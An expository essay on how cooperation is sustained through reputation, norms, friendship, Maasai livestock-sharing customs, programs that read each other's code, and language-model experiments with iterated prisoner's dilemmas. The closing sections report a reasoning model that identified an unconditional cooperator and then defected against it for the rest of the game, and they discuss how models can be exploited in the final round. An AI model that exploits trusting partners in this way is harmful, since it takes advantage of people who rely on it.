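Reputation allows people to benefit from observations that they didn't make themselves. Suppose people meet each partner only once, and that a share *y* of them refuse to help anyone they know to be a defector. Suppose also that news of a defector reaches each new partner with probability *q*. A defector then receives help in a share 1 − *yq* of meetings, while a cooperator always receives it. Cooperation can last only if

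*yq* ≥ *k*/*B*.

With *B* = 3 and *k* = 1, one third of the population must act on reputations if everyone hears about them, and two thirds must if only half of new partners do. The rest can help everyone without checking reputations. But if everybody did that, a bad reputation would not harm its owner, and defectors would spread however much people gossiped.

People who act on others' reputations also have to protect their own. If observers count refusals to help without considering the reasons, someone who refuses to help a defector looks no better than a defector. McNamara and colleagues recall an objection of this kind by Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein. If people are judged only by how often they help, they should consider their own reputation, not the recipient's, when deciding whether to help. Nobody would then have a reason to shun defectors.

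The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined how a community could solve this problem. They considered every rule that labels people good or bad according to what they did, what label they already had and what label the recipient had. Combined with every way of acting on these labels, this gave 4,096 possibilities. Eight of them, which became known as the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and evolutionarily stable. All eight have these features:

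- Helping a good person earns or preserves a good name.
- Refusing to help a good person brings a bad name.
- A good person who refuses to help a bad one keeps a good name.

The third feature removes Leimar and Hammerstein's objection, because people no longer harm themselves by shunning a defector. The first feature lets people who have lost their good reputation regain it.

The eight rules differ on how to judge a good person who helps a bad one. Under four of them, this person gets a bad reputation, so unconditional cooperators lose their good name for helping bad people, even though they have never refused anyone help. Unconditional cooperators keep their good name under the other four rules but still do slightly worse than people who discriminate. This is because Ohtsuki and Iwasa assume that occasional mistakes always leave a few people with bad reputations, and discriminating players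 save *k* each time they refuse to help one.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa also assume that everyone agrees on who is good. If Ann has heard that Carl is a cheat and Bob hasn't, then when Ann refuses to help Carl, Bob will think she
refused to help a good person. Bob may then refuse to help Ann, and people who don't know why may think less of him. Individuals can therefore stop observing their partners only if someone else observes them well and others believe what that observer reports.

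Third parties can also punish defectors. If a defector has a chance *s* of being caught and fined an amount *F*, defecting brings no net gain as long as *sF* ≥ *k*. If *k* = 1 and one in ten defections is detected, a fine of 10 is enough. People can then cooperate without observing their partners, because an inspector does the monitoring.

*Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (2025) points out that many animals, not just people with inspectors, use punishment to restrain group members who cheat. But punishing takes effort, and everyone gains from it whether or not they help. The temptation to leave the punishing to others creates a second cooperation problem, unless the community pays its punishers or thinks badly of those who shirk. Shunning is easier to sustain in this respect, because a person who refuses to help a defector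 saves the effort of helping.

### What a few inflexible people can change

One arrangement appears to work without reputations, because people respond to how others in general have treated them and don't need to know anything about their present partner. Each person cooperates with every stranger until someone defects against them, and then defects against everybody. A single defection would gradually spread through the community and end all cooperation, so nobody wants to defect first. Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed in the 1990s that this can be an equilibrium in a large but finite population.

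Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, explain why such cooperation is fragile. One person who always defects is enough to destroy it, and a large community will almost certainly include someone like this. Once people know that such a person may exist, they will expect the collapse to have begun, even if nobody has yet defected against them.

Heller and Mohlin then ask whether records of past behaviour can do better. In their main model, strangers meet at random, and each sees a few of the other's past choices. Most players do whatever benefits them most in the long run, but a small share follow fixed rules, such as cooperating half the time whatever they see. The outcome depends on whether a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator or against another defector.

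If defecting brings a larger gain against a cooperator than against a defector, the only equilibrium that remains is one in which everyone except the inflexible players defects. The inflexible players make records informative, since someone who has defected often is likely to do so again. But people then gain most by defecting against partners with good records, which is the opposite of what would sustain cooperation.

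Cooperation can last if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by defecting against a defector. Each player sees two of the partner's past choices. Flexible players cooperate if both were cooperative and defect if neither was. If they see exactly one defection, one sixth of them defect and five sixths overlook it. This proportion makes the two responses equally good. Defecting after seeing one defection gains about 1.33 on average, because the partner will defect one time in six. But on average two later partners will see the new defection, and each will defect in response with probability 1/6. Each such response causes a loss of 4, so the expected loss is also about 1.33.

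The donation game lies exactly on the border, because helping lowers a player's payoff by *k* whatever the partner does. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can still be an equilibrium there, but that only defection is evolutionarily stable. Refusing to help saves a player *k* whatever the partner's record, so players have no firm reason to treat partners with good and bad records differently.

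More detailed information can make up for this. If people see what both sides did in a partner's past meetings, cooperation can be an equilibrium when *k* is less than half of *B*, as it is in the running example. If they see only how the partner treated people who cooperated, cooperation can be an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a defector then doesn't appear on a person's record, much as refusing to help a bad person doesn't harm a person's reputation under the leading eight. So people who hear that Bob refused to help Carl also need to know whether Carl had been cooperating.

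## Social norms against keeping accounts

In many places it is bad manners to keep track of what friends owe, and Maasai herders in East Africa give cattle to certain partners without creating a debt. These customs seem to require people to ignore what their partners have done. If people followed them unconditionally, a defector could take help for years without returning it, as in a population of unconditional cooperators. But a custom can depend on how people behave even if it doesn't mention a partner's record.

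### What a rule requires and why people obey it

People follow a social norm, in Bicchieri's sense, because they expect others to follow it and to expect it of them. Some think this expectation is reasonable, while others comply only to avoid disapproval or win approval. *The Rules We Live By* therefore treats the preference for following a norm as conditional on these expectations. A norm exists if enough people know the rule and have this conditional preference, even if few currently follow the rule. Bicchieri's example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that during a famine the Ik of Uganda mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and put them under an obligation. They never returned favours because they avoided receiving any, but the norm of returning favours explains why they worked at night.

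The rule "help your friends when they need it, and don't count" is unconditional in content, since it applies whatever the friend has done. But whether people obey it may depend on what they think others do. One test is to ask what a person would do if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri would keep brushing her teeth, which is a habit, and keep refusing to kill, which is a moral rule. Someone who doesn't count favours, but would start if they learned that everyone else does, is following a social norm.

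Suppose that in a village of 100 people, ten always count favours. Sixty help without counting as long as they believe that at least half the village does the same, and the other thirty do so as long as they believe that at least 85% does. Ninety people then follow the norm against counting. If one of them starts counting, nobody else changes. If six of the sixty start counting, only 84 followers remain, so the thirty start counting too and 54 followers are left. If eleven of the sixty start counting, the thirty join them, which leaves 49 followers, and then those 49 also start counting.

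Villagers can ignore any one neighbour's record only because the group is large enough for one person's conduct to make little difference. Bicchieri allows that a group of a few people can have a norm. But if two friends have a private rule against counting, each can judge whether "others" follow it only by watching their friend, and a norm between two people is hard to tell apart from reciprocity.

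Following a norm also changes which outcomes people prefer. In the donation game, a selfish player would most like to defect while the partner cooperates, for a payoff of 3. A norm follower most prefers mutual cooperation, although it pays only 2, followed by mutual defection, cheating a cooperator, and being the only one to cooperate. Such a player cooperates with people who will probably cooperate and defects against people who probably won't. But someone who never came to care about the norm still gains by cheating unless others notice refusals to help and respond to them. A norm against keeping accounts can therefore hardly forbid all observation of partners.

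### Friends who keep no accounts

*Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships* (Clark and Mills, 1979) distinguishes two kinds of relationship by the accepted reason for giving. In communal relationships, typically between friends or relatives, people give because the other person needs something. In exchange relationships, typically between business partners, they give because they have received something.

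Clark explains in Faculti's *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships* (2023) that people who had done someone a favour liked that person more for returning it if they preferred an exchange relationship, but less if they wanted a communal one. Clark and Waddell led participants to expect either an exchange or a communal relationship with a person who was secretly working for the experimenters. This person asked for a favour and either promised to repay it or didn't. When no repayment was offered, participants saw the person as exploitative if they expected an exchange relationship, but not if they expected a communal one.

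Hoffman and colleagues cite similar findings. People cooperated more with a stranger who had just given them a gift, but not with a friend who had done the same. They took more care to draw attention to their own contributions when dealing with strangers than with friends. They were offended when close friends, but not strangers, repaid a kindness at once, and they judged friendships with immediate repayment to be less close. The anthropologist Joan Silk concluded in 2003 that friendship doesn't fit the logic of models of reciprocity, and called this a puzzle for evolutionary analysis.

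Friends still pay close attention to each other, but friendship seems to shift that attention from what people have put in to what they need. In *Keeping Track of Needs and Inputs of Friends and Strangers*, Clark, Mills and Corcoran (1989) counted how often participants looked at a set of lights. In one condition, a change in the lights would mean that the other person needed help, which the participant could not give. In another, it would mean that the other person had made a substantial contribution to a joint task. The lights never changed. Participants checked for signs of need more often when the other person was a friend, and for contributions more often when the other person was a stranger.

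It is less clear that a social norm produces this behaviour. Bicchieri thinks that benevolence may be enough to guide people among family and friends, and that norms matter mainly between strangers. People take offence at prompt repayment, which suggests that they have expectations about how friends should behave. But they may simply be hurt, because repayment suggests that the other person wants to keep some distance. The experiments don't test whether people would begin to count favours if they thought everyone else did, which would help distinguish a norm from personal affection.

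If there is a norm against keeping accounts, it may be partly about appearances. Bicchieri points out that people can publicly support a norm about private conduct while many of them secretly break it. Others can't see a mental tally, so many people might keep a rough count while believing that nobody else does.

The evidence is also limited because most of the carefully controlled studies took place in the United States and Europe, often with college students, as Xue (2014) notes in *Friendship and Social Relationships in a Tibetan Village*. In China, West Africa and Indonesia, practical support such as lending money seems to matter more to friendship than emotional support. Xue's study of gifts in the village of Gashari includes a page from a funeral gift book, so people can keep records of some gifts and still have friends.

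### Why repayment offends

Hoffman and colleagues explain these findings with the envelope game. If close friends cooperate without looking, they respond only to the long-run value of the friendship, which one recent favour hardly changes. Someone who repays a favour at once is either weighing costs and benefits or suspects that the friend was doing so.

But the envelope game doesn't directly cover a recent gift, because the gift is part of the partner's record, not part of the temptation. A friend who responds to the long-run payoffs must also find out what they are, which requires at least a loose impression of how the other person has behaved over the years.

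A gift from a friend might also change nothing for a simpler reason. Suppose people judge how likely someone is to help by taking that person's record and adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A stranger with no record starts at 50%, and a single kind act raises the estimate to 67%. A friend who has helped 48 times out of 50 starts at 94.2%, and another kind act raises this to 94.3%. People who kept perfect accounts would therefore react more to a stranger's gift than to a friend's. But they would have no reason to resent repayment. The offence people take at being repaid is therefore better evidence for Hoffman and colleagues' explanation than the gift experiment is.

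Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, give a different explanation. Bankers prefer to lend to people who don't need money, because those who need it most are the least likely to repay. Our ancestors faced the same problem when they were ill, injured or short of food. Help could then save their lives, but anyone who helped only in the hope of a return had little reason to help them.

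Tooby and Cosmides propose that people solved this problem by becoming hard to replace. Suppose two of your friends are gravely ill. Nursing either would leave you worse off by 5 and give that friend an even chance of recovery, and without it the friend will die. Zoe would bring you benefits worth 20 in future, but if she died, other people could supply 18 of them. Yusuf would bring you only 15, but other people could supply only 3. The average benefit to you is 0.5 × 2 = 1 from nursing Zoe and 0.5 × 12 = 6 from nursing Yusuf. Only the second is more than 5, so it makes sense to nurse Yusuf, although Zoe is the more useful friend. What either of them has done for you in the past matters only as a clue to what they will do in future.

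On this view, a friend who insists on settling up immediately is treating the relationship as if neither person has much stake in the other. Tooby and Cosmides argue that people fall back on explicit exchange when trust is low. They see the same awkwardness in buying a friend's car as in settling up immediately.

The theory's main weakness is a lack of direct tests. Tooby and Cosmides expected people to cultivate unusual skills and to be jealous of anyone who offers their friends the same benefits, but in 1996 they knew of no experimental studies of these traits and relied on everyday observation. The theory can also be made to fit both desertion and devotion. It predicts that people will abandon a friend who can be replaced and is unlikely to recover. But Tooby and Cosmides add that being valued by someone gives you a stake in that person, which gives them a greater stake in you, and so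 on, until a slight attachment becomes a deep one.

The two explanations differ about help in a crisis. Tooby and Cosmides expect such help to change a person's feelings far more than ordinary favours do, because fair-weather friends and true friends behave alike when times are good. Hoffman and colleagues emphasise that single acts make little difference. The experiments with small gifts can't distinguish the two explanations. A test would have to measure whether people become more willing to help a friend who has recently supported them through an illness.

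### Whether friends notice a lasting imbalance

Both explanations imply that friends eventually react if one of them gets little out of the friendship. Hoffman and colleagues expect friends to react to a lasting change in what the relationship brings. Tooby and Cosmides argue that people have time for only a few close friends and may turn to someone more rewarding, and that this possibility keeps friends benefiting each other. In their account, friends take note of everything they get from each other, including good company, so they observe more than a reciprocator does.

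There is little direct evidence. Studies have found that friends tolerate short-term imbalances better than strangers do, but an experiment on one favour can't show what happens after ten years of one-sided help. In PsyPost's *Beyond transactions*, researchers who study sharing in different cultures advise people whose friends ask too much to weigh the pros and cons. They evidently think friends can sometimes make such assessments.

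It is sensible to wait before taking stock, because a short record is weak evidence of whether a friendship is one-sided. Suppose two friends need help equally often, at random, and always give it. After ten favours, there is an 11% chance that one of them has done at least eight. After forty, the chance that one has done at least 32 is about one in 5,500. An 80% share is therefore probably bad luck after ten favours, but almost certainly not after forty.

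Even the second need not be the fault of the friend who received more, since that friend may be ill more often. Refusals show fault better than totals do, because a friend who has received 32 favours and never turned down a request has done nothing wrong by the communal standard. Friends can therefore ignore who is ahead and how promptly they return favours, while still noticing what the other person needs, whether they help when asked, and whether they seem to be counting.

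### Osotua: giving cattle without debt

In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis compares old friends we know we can depend on even after years apart to partners in a Maasai custom called *osotua* ("umbilical cord"). One partner may ask the other for livestock after a misfortune such as drought, disease or theft, and the other gives it if able. The gift creates no debt. According to *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game*, Maasai consider it inappropriate even to use the verb "to pay" about such gifts.

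The Maasai refuse to keep accounts in one kind of relationship but do keep them in another, called *esile*, which means "debt". The borrower must return an animal at least as valuable as the one received, and heirs inherit any unpaid debt. A lender who forgives the debt may afterwards call the borrower *Pasile*, "one whose debt I have forgiven", as a mild public reproach.

Aktipis, Cronk and de Aguiar (2011), in *Risk-Pooling and Herd Survival*, first simulated osotua and found that herds survived longer with it than with no gifts, or than with random gifts made equally often. Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, then compared it with debt. Their model has two households, each starting with 70 animals and needing at least 64. Herds grow by an average of 3.4% a year, but random droughts and disease reduce them by an average of about 3% a year, so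 a household can easily fall below the minimum.

A household asks for animals only when it has fewer than 64. Under osotua, the partner gives what it can without falling below 64. Under account-keeping, the partner also checks the record. It gives nothing if the other household still owes animals or has taken too long to repay in the past, and it never gives more than a credit limit allows.

Pairs that followed osotua kept their herds alive longest, pairs that kept accounts came second, and pairs that never exchanged animals came last. The table also shows the correlation between partners' herd survival times, which is higher when partners share more of their risk, and the Gini coefficient of wealth, which is 0 if every household has the same amount and 1 if one household has everything.

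| | No exchange | Account-keeping | Osotua |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation between partners' survival** | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| **Inequality of wealth (Gini)** | 0.576 | 0.516 | 0.418 |

An example suggests how keeping accounts can leave a herder with too few animals. Suppose Saitoti has 100 animals and a drought leaves Lemayian with 55. Saitoti gives him nine, which brings him up to 64. Another bad year then reduces Lemayian's herd to 58. If the two keep accounts, Lemayian still owes nine animals and gets no more, although Saitoti has plenty. Under osotua he gets another six, which brings him back to 64. Repaying can also be dangerous. If Lemayian's herd had instead grown to 75 and he had returned the nine, a 10% loss would have cut his herd from 66 to about 59, rather than leaving him with the roughly 67 he would have had if he had kept them.

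The advantage of osotua was greatest when disasters destroyed 20–30% of a herd, or when they struck in 5–10% of years. Osotua made no difference when disasters were so rare or mild that every herd survived, or so frequent and severe that every herd died. Debt may work just as well when people can predict their needs. Aktipis and colleagues imagine one person always in need on Tuesdays and another always in need on Fridays, who could easily take turns. The Human Generosity Project's *What are “Need-Based Transfers”?* gives this as the reason the Maasai have both customs. Maasai commonly use esile to raise cash or to get a particular kind of animal for a ceremony, and they know about ceremonies in advance.

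The simulations show that osotua is better for both partners if both follow it. They don't show that it would spread or withstand cheating, because the simulated herders didn't choose their rules. Aktipis and colleagues also varied how often herders gave when they were asked and able to. Osotua and account-keeping reliably did better than no exchange only if herders gave at least 80% of the time.

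Aktipis and colleagues compare the choice between the two rules to a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. This fits Bicchieri's account of why people obey norms. A herder who gives without counting does well if his partner does the same, so he has reason to follow the custom only if he expects his partner to do so. Because the custom has a name and everybody knows its rules, each partner can be fairly confident of what the other will do.

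### What osotua partners still watch

Under osotua, a partner cheats by asking when he is not in need or by refusing when he could help, but not by receiving more than he has given. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* adds that partners should manage their herds responsibly, since a man who expects to be rescued might otherwise take foolish risks. To detect these offences, a partner has to know roughly how many animals the other has and how he looks after them.

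This is easier with cattle than with money. Among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders in Kenya, the number of animals in a man's herd had a correlation of 0.984 with the number he owned, so neighbours could judge his wealth accurately by looking at his herd. This was true even though the Maasai allow a man to place animals in someone else's herd and still own them, which could let him hide his wealth. Need-based giving is more vulnerable to cheating when people can conceal what they have, according to a 2021 study that Claessens, in *The Survival Game*, lists among his work.

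The duty to give seems to matter more than the duty to ask sparingly. The model in *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* includes people who refuse to help and people who make greedy requests. Refusals always did long-term harm, and did more in larger partnerships, while greedy requests did little or none. Partners who can watch for only one offence should therefore watch for refusals.

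Osotua partners also choose each other carefully, because Maasai describe the relationship as unbreakable once formed. Aktipis and colleagues suspect that it may still be acceptable to end one with a greedy, stingy or irresponsible partner, but not with an unlucky one. They left this question for later fieldwork.

The Maasai are not the only people who give according to need. In *A friend in need is a friend indeed*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues report an experiment with Agta hunter-gatherers in which need predicted who gave resources to whom, but cooperators' tendency to favour one another did not. PsyPost describes similar customs in Fiji and among the Ik, whom Turnbull saw hiding from each other's generosity. A norm of sharing can evidently exist even in a community too hungry to follow it.

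Osotua partners therefore ignore the balance of past gifts and pay attention to present need, ability to help and care of the herd. They also look, in the envelope game's sense, because a man who receives a request must work out how many animals he can spare. His partner has no reason to resent this, since the custom excuses a refusal that protects the giver's survival, and anyone who can see his herd can judge whether the excuse is true.

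## Exploitation of those who do not look, and safeguards

Osotua partners watch for refusals because a partner who withholds cattle can ruin them. Player 1 in the envelope game faces no such danger, because player 2 can only continue or leave, and player 1 gets *a* in every round of cooperation whichever player 2 chooses. In the running example, the worst outcome for a CWOL player is a relationship that ends after one round with a payoff of 1. Because the model doesn't allow exploitation, it can't show that people who don't look are safe when their partners have more options.

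### A partner who can also defect

Suppose that after player 1 cooperates, player 2 can either deal fairly or cheat. Fair dealing gives each of them 1, as before. If player 2 cheats, they get 3 and player 1 gets −3. In the proofreading story, the writer might cheat by presenting the colleague's best idea as their own.

If player 1 ignores player 2's actions as well as the temptation, player 2 can cheat in every round and gain an average total of 15, while player 1 loses 15. If player 1 instead leaves as soon as player 2 cheats, player 2 gets 3 by cheating and 5 by being fair. This gives player 2 a reason to be fair, and player 1 can expect 5 again.

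Player 1 can follow this rule with every envelope shut, because player 1 can learn whether player 2 cheated in the last round before the next envelope arrives. The rule doesn't make player 1 less reliable, because a fair partner never gives player 1 a reason to leave. Similarly, a colleague can agree to read papers of any length and still refuse to work with someone who steals ideas. Hoffman and colleagues describe anger in a similar way, as "punishing without looking", because an angry person responds to a wrong without considering how much it will take to retaliate.

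Player 2's gain from cheating may vary too. If it is usually 3 but is 12 in one round in ten, the average is 3.9, which is still less than the relationship's value of 5. Both players can then cooperate without looking, as long as each would leave if the other looked or cheated.

Player 1 can deter cheating by checking only some rounds, chosen at random. Player 2 gains an extra 2 by cheating once but risks the rest of the relationship, which is worth 4, so catching half of all cheating is enough. In a relationship that lasts twenty rounds on average, catching 11% is enough.

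Checking still takes effort and produces false alarms. If each check lowers player 1's payoff by 0.2, checking half the rounds reduces the value of the relationship from 5 to 4.5. If player 1 instead checks every round, leaves at the first sign of cheating and mistakes 5% of fair rounds for cheating, false alarms alone reduce the value to about 4.2.

Checking on a partner can also accidentally reveal your own temptation to defect. If you ask a competitor whether your business partner has been negotiating behind your back, you may hear what the competitor would pay you to switch sides. Your partner may then suspect that you asked in order to find out. To avoid this, you could have an accountant examine your partner's dealings and report only whether your partner has been honest, but you would have to pay the accountant and trust their report.

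### When the odds change unnoticed

A CWOL player doesn't know what is in any particular envelope, but still relies on a belief about what envelopes usually contain. In the running example, not looking is worthwhile because the average temptation is 3 and the relationship is worth 5. Any of the following changes would reverse this if the other values stayed the same:

| | Value in the example | CWOL stops paying |
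|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a low temptation (*p*)** | 0.9 | Below 0.7 |
| **High temptation (*c*ₕ)** | 12 | Above 32 |
| **Continuation probability (*w*)** | 0.8 | Below 2/3 |
| **Player 1's payoff from cooperation (*a*)** | 1 | Below 0.6 |

Smaller changes can combine to have the same effect. If *p* fell to 0.8, the average temptation would be 4. If the high temptation rose to 20 instead, the average would be 3.8. If both happened, the average would be 5.6, and player 1 would do better to defect without looking.

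In the envelope game, a player who misses such a change only misses out on a gain, because cooperating always brings *a*. Outside the game, a large request can leave the helper worse off. Suppose reading a short paper is worth 2 to the colleague and reading an enormous one is worth −8. If one paper in ten is enormous, the average is 1, as in the example. If two in ten are, the average is 0, and if three in ten are, the colleague loses an average of 1 per paper.

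A partner who decides how much to ask for can push the colleague towards these limits. For example, a writer who knows that the colleague never asks how long a draft is may send them the longest drafts and give the short ones to people who ask.

People who do not look can be exploited even if nobody intends it. Suppose ten colleagues each receive ten papers, one of them enormous. Nine colleagues ask about length and refuse their enormous paper, so the writers of those papers turn to the tenth, who never asks. The tenth ends up with nineteen papers, ten of them enormous. The chance that a paper sent to the tenth colleague is short has fallen from 90% to 47%, although the writers are producing the same papers as before.

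Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that people in love lose out by ignoring temptations. They suggest that the loved person has to make up for this by investing in the relationship, and that this is why people avoid strong affection from someone with whom they don't want a long-term relationship. By the same reasoning, a fair writer who starts sending longer papers should do more for the colleague in return. If the requests grow and the writer's help doesn't, the colleague has reason to worry.

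The colleague can guard against this by reviewing the average instead of each paper. Noting a paper's length after reading it doesn't count as looking, because the colleague has already decided to read it. Suppose the colleague reconsiders the arrangement if at least five of the last twenty papers were enormous. This rule has a 4% chance of a false alarm if the true share is still one in ten, and a 95% chance of detecting a rise to four in ten.

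Reviews are less reliable in short relationships. If the colleague has read only five papers and reconsiders when at least two were enormous, the chance of a false alarm is 8% and the chance of noticing the change is 66%. An increase in the size of the enormous papers is even harder to notice, since there is a 59% chance that none of the five is enormous. It helps to pool experience across several writers, which would also let the colleague who never asks notice that they are receiving the papers everyone else has rejected.

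The main drawback is that a partner may mistake a review for a look, and a review that begins when a thick envelope arrives is a look. Reviews are therefore better held on fixed dates, when no request is pending. The partner loses some security because the colleague may withdraw after a review, but if the colleague was helping only because they had misjudged the odds, the partner's security depended on that mistake.

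Another safeguard is a cap on losses. The colleague can announce that nobody should send a paper longer than 100 pages. The writer knows the length and applies the limit, so the colleague still doesn't have to ask. If this removes the high temptation in the running example, one round in ten passes without a request, and each player's expected total falls from 5 to 4.5. The largest remaining temptation is 2, so player 2 no longer has a reason to mind if player 1 looks.

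With the cap, the writer gets no help with a very long paper, which is when help matters most. The colleague could instead promise three hours of reading for any paper, but would then not finish reading the longest ones.

### Programs that read each other's code

Someone who helps whatever others do can also attract people who have no intention of helping in return. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study an extreme case, in which two computer programs read each other's source code and then play a prisoner's dilemma once. The programs know all the payoffs, so the unconditional cooperator among them ignores the partner's behaviour, not the temptation. Four of the programs are:

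- **CooperateBot**, which always cooperates.
- **DefectBot**, which always defects.
- **FairBot**, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.
- **PrudentBot**, which cooperates if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot.

With the payoffs of the donation game, where *B* = 3 and *k* = 1, the program at the left earns the following:

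| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too. It finds no such proof for DefectBot, so it defects. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable, provided the axioms of arithmetic they use prove only true statements.

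The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a statement has a proof if one can prove that it would be true if it had one. If the statement that both FairBots cooperate had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This argument meets the theorem's condition, so the proof exists and both FairBots cooperate.

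CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's first test but fails the second, because it would cooperate even with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and earns 3, while CooperateBot loses 1. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the second test because they defect against DefectBot. An argument like the one for two FairBots then shows that PrudentBot cooperates with both.

For its second test, PrudentBot needs the added assumption that ordinary arithmetic is free of contradictions. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. A contradiction in ordinary arithmetic would make everything provable, including that DefectBot cooperates, and ordinary arithmetic can't prove that it has no contradictions.

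The test against DefectBot is essential. Barasz and colleagues prove that any program of this kind that considers only how others treat it and provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with it, so it cannot tell them apart.

FairBot as described would need unlimited time to search for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) deals with versions that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. Such a FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot once the limit allows a very short proof. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check the proof of cooperation through Löb's theorem.

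### Whether exploiting CooperateBot is right

Barasz and colleagues regard it as a defect of FairBot that it cooperates with CooperateBot. They consider the objection that it is a virtue to cooperate with someone who trusts you blindly, and answer it with the example of a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect friends. The virus could mutate into something much worse but doesn't, so with suitable payoffs the person is in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot. Yet nobody would feel obliged to go out and spread the virus in return for it not mutating.

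The example shows that we don't owe cooperation to everything that behaves like CooperateBot. But most people care about a generous friend in a way they don't care about a virus. Barasz and colleagues accept that for someone who cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, this would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The donation game stops being one well before you care about both players equally. If you value the other player's gains more than a third as much as your own, you do better by helping, even if the other player would help you anyway.

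The dispute is therefore partly about what the payoffs mean. If they already include everything a player cares about, exploiting CooperateBot gives the player more of what they want. But if they are only amounts of money, we can't use the cold virus example to decide whether to take money from a trusting person.

Exploiting CooperateBots also has an evolutionary advantage. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots earn the same payoff of 2 as everyone else and can spread by neutral drift, which later lets DefectBots invade. In a population of PrudentBots, a CooperateBot earns −1 and soon disappears. However, FairBots can drift into this population, so the protection may not last. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that different versions of PrudentBot cooperate with one another, so a program can exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with other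 programs that exploit it.

But third parties can make exploitation unprofitable. For example, a guardian program could cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with both it and CooperateBot. FairBot would earn 2 from each guardian, and PrudentBot would earn 0. PrudentBot earns only 1 more than FairBot from each CooperateBot, so FairBot does better overall if there is more than one guardian for every two CooperateBots.

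Barasz and colleagues point out that no program is best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. They doubt that the oddest examples would arise naturally. A guardian seems more plausible, because people often avoid those who take advantage of the trusting.

FairBot protects itself by cooperating only when it can prove that its partner will cooperate. This requires reliable access to the partner's code and possibly an enormous amount of computation. People have neither, so they must judge their partners mostly by past behavior.

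### Language models that recognise a cooperator

Language models can also work out from a partner's record that the partner always cooperates. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against simple programs. The researchers told the model that the game would probably continue after each round, but not that it would last thirty rounds or what strategy its opponent used.

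In one game against an unconditional cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. With donation-game payoffs, the cooperator would have gained 14 in the first seven rounds and lost 23 in the rest, compared with a gain of 60 if the model had always cooperated. In round 14 of one such game, the model's written reasoning included the sentence "So regardless of my choice, the opponent has always Cooperated." Soon afterwards, its probability of defecting rose sharply. Across 50 games against this opponent, the model usually recognised it as an unconditional cooperator by rounds 11–20 and kept defecting.

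A player who can't read a partner's code may have to defect to find out whether the partner will retaliate, but this test can go wrong. When the model played against a tit-for-tat opponent, it misidentified that opponent in almost half the rounds. As both players' defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook this opponent for an unconditional defector and kept defecting, although cooperating would have earned a higher payoff.

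### Language models that keep cooperating

Experiments have also tested how models respond when a partner defects. The models' instructions tell them the payoffs, so these experiments test only whether they ignore the partner's conduct, not whether they cooperate without looking at the payoffs.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten kinds of cooperation game, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often six of the models cooperated in the round after their partner cooperated or defected.

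| | After cooperation | After defection | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 50.7% | 22.8% | 27.9 |
| **Ministral 14B** | 48.3% | 24.1% | 24.2 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

None of these models is close to cooperating unconditionally. A model that helped a partner who always defects in the donation game as often as Ministral cooperated after a defection would lose about 2.4 over ten rounds, while an unconditional cooperator would lose 10. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate, the loss would be less than 0.5, even though Opus cooperated more than any other model overall.

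In the running example, the limit on safe forgiveness means that a model deters defection only if it cooperates at least 42 percentage points more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. Three of the six models fall short, and Llama cooperated more often after a defection. These comparisons are rough because Affonso combined games with different payoffs.

Some models that otherwise reciprocate can be exploited in the last round. All the models were told that these games would last ten rounds, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, when it could no longer respond to a defection. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round. A partner who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects could therefore often take advantage of Claude Opus 4.6, but only once per game.

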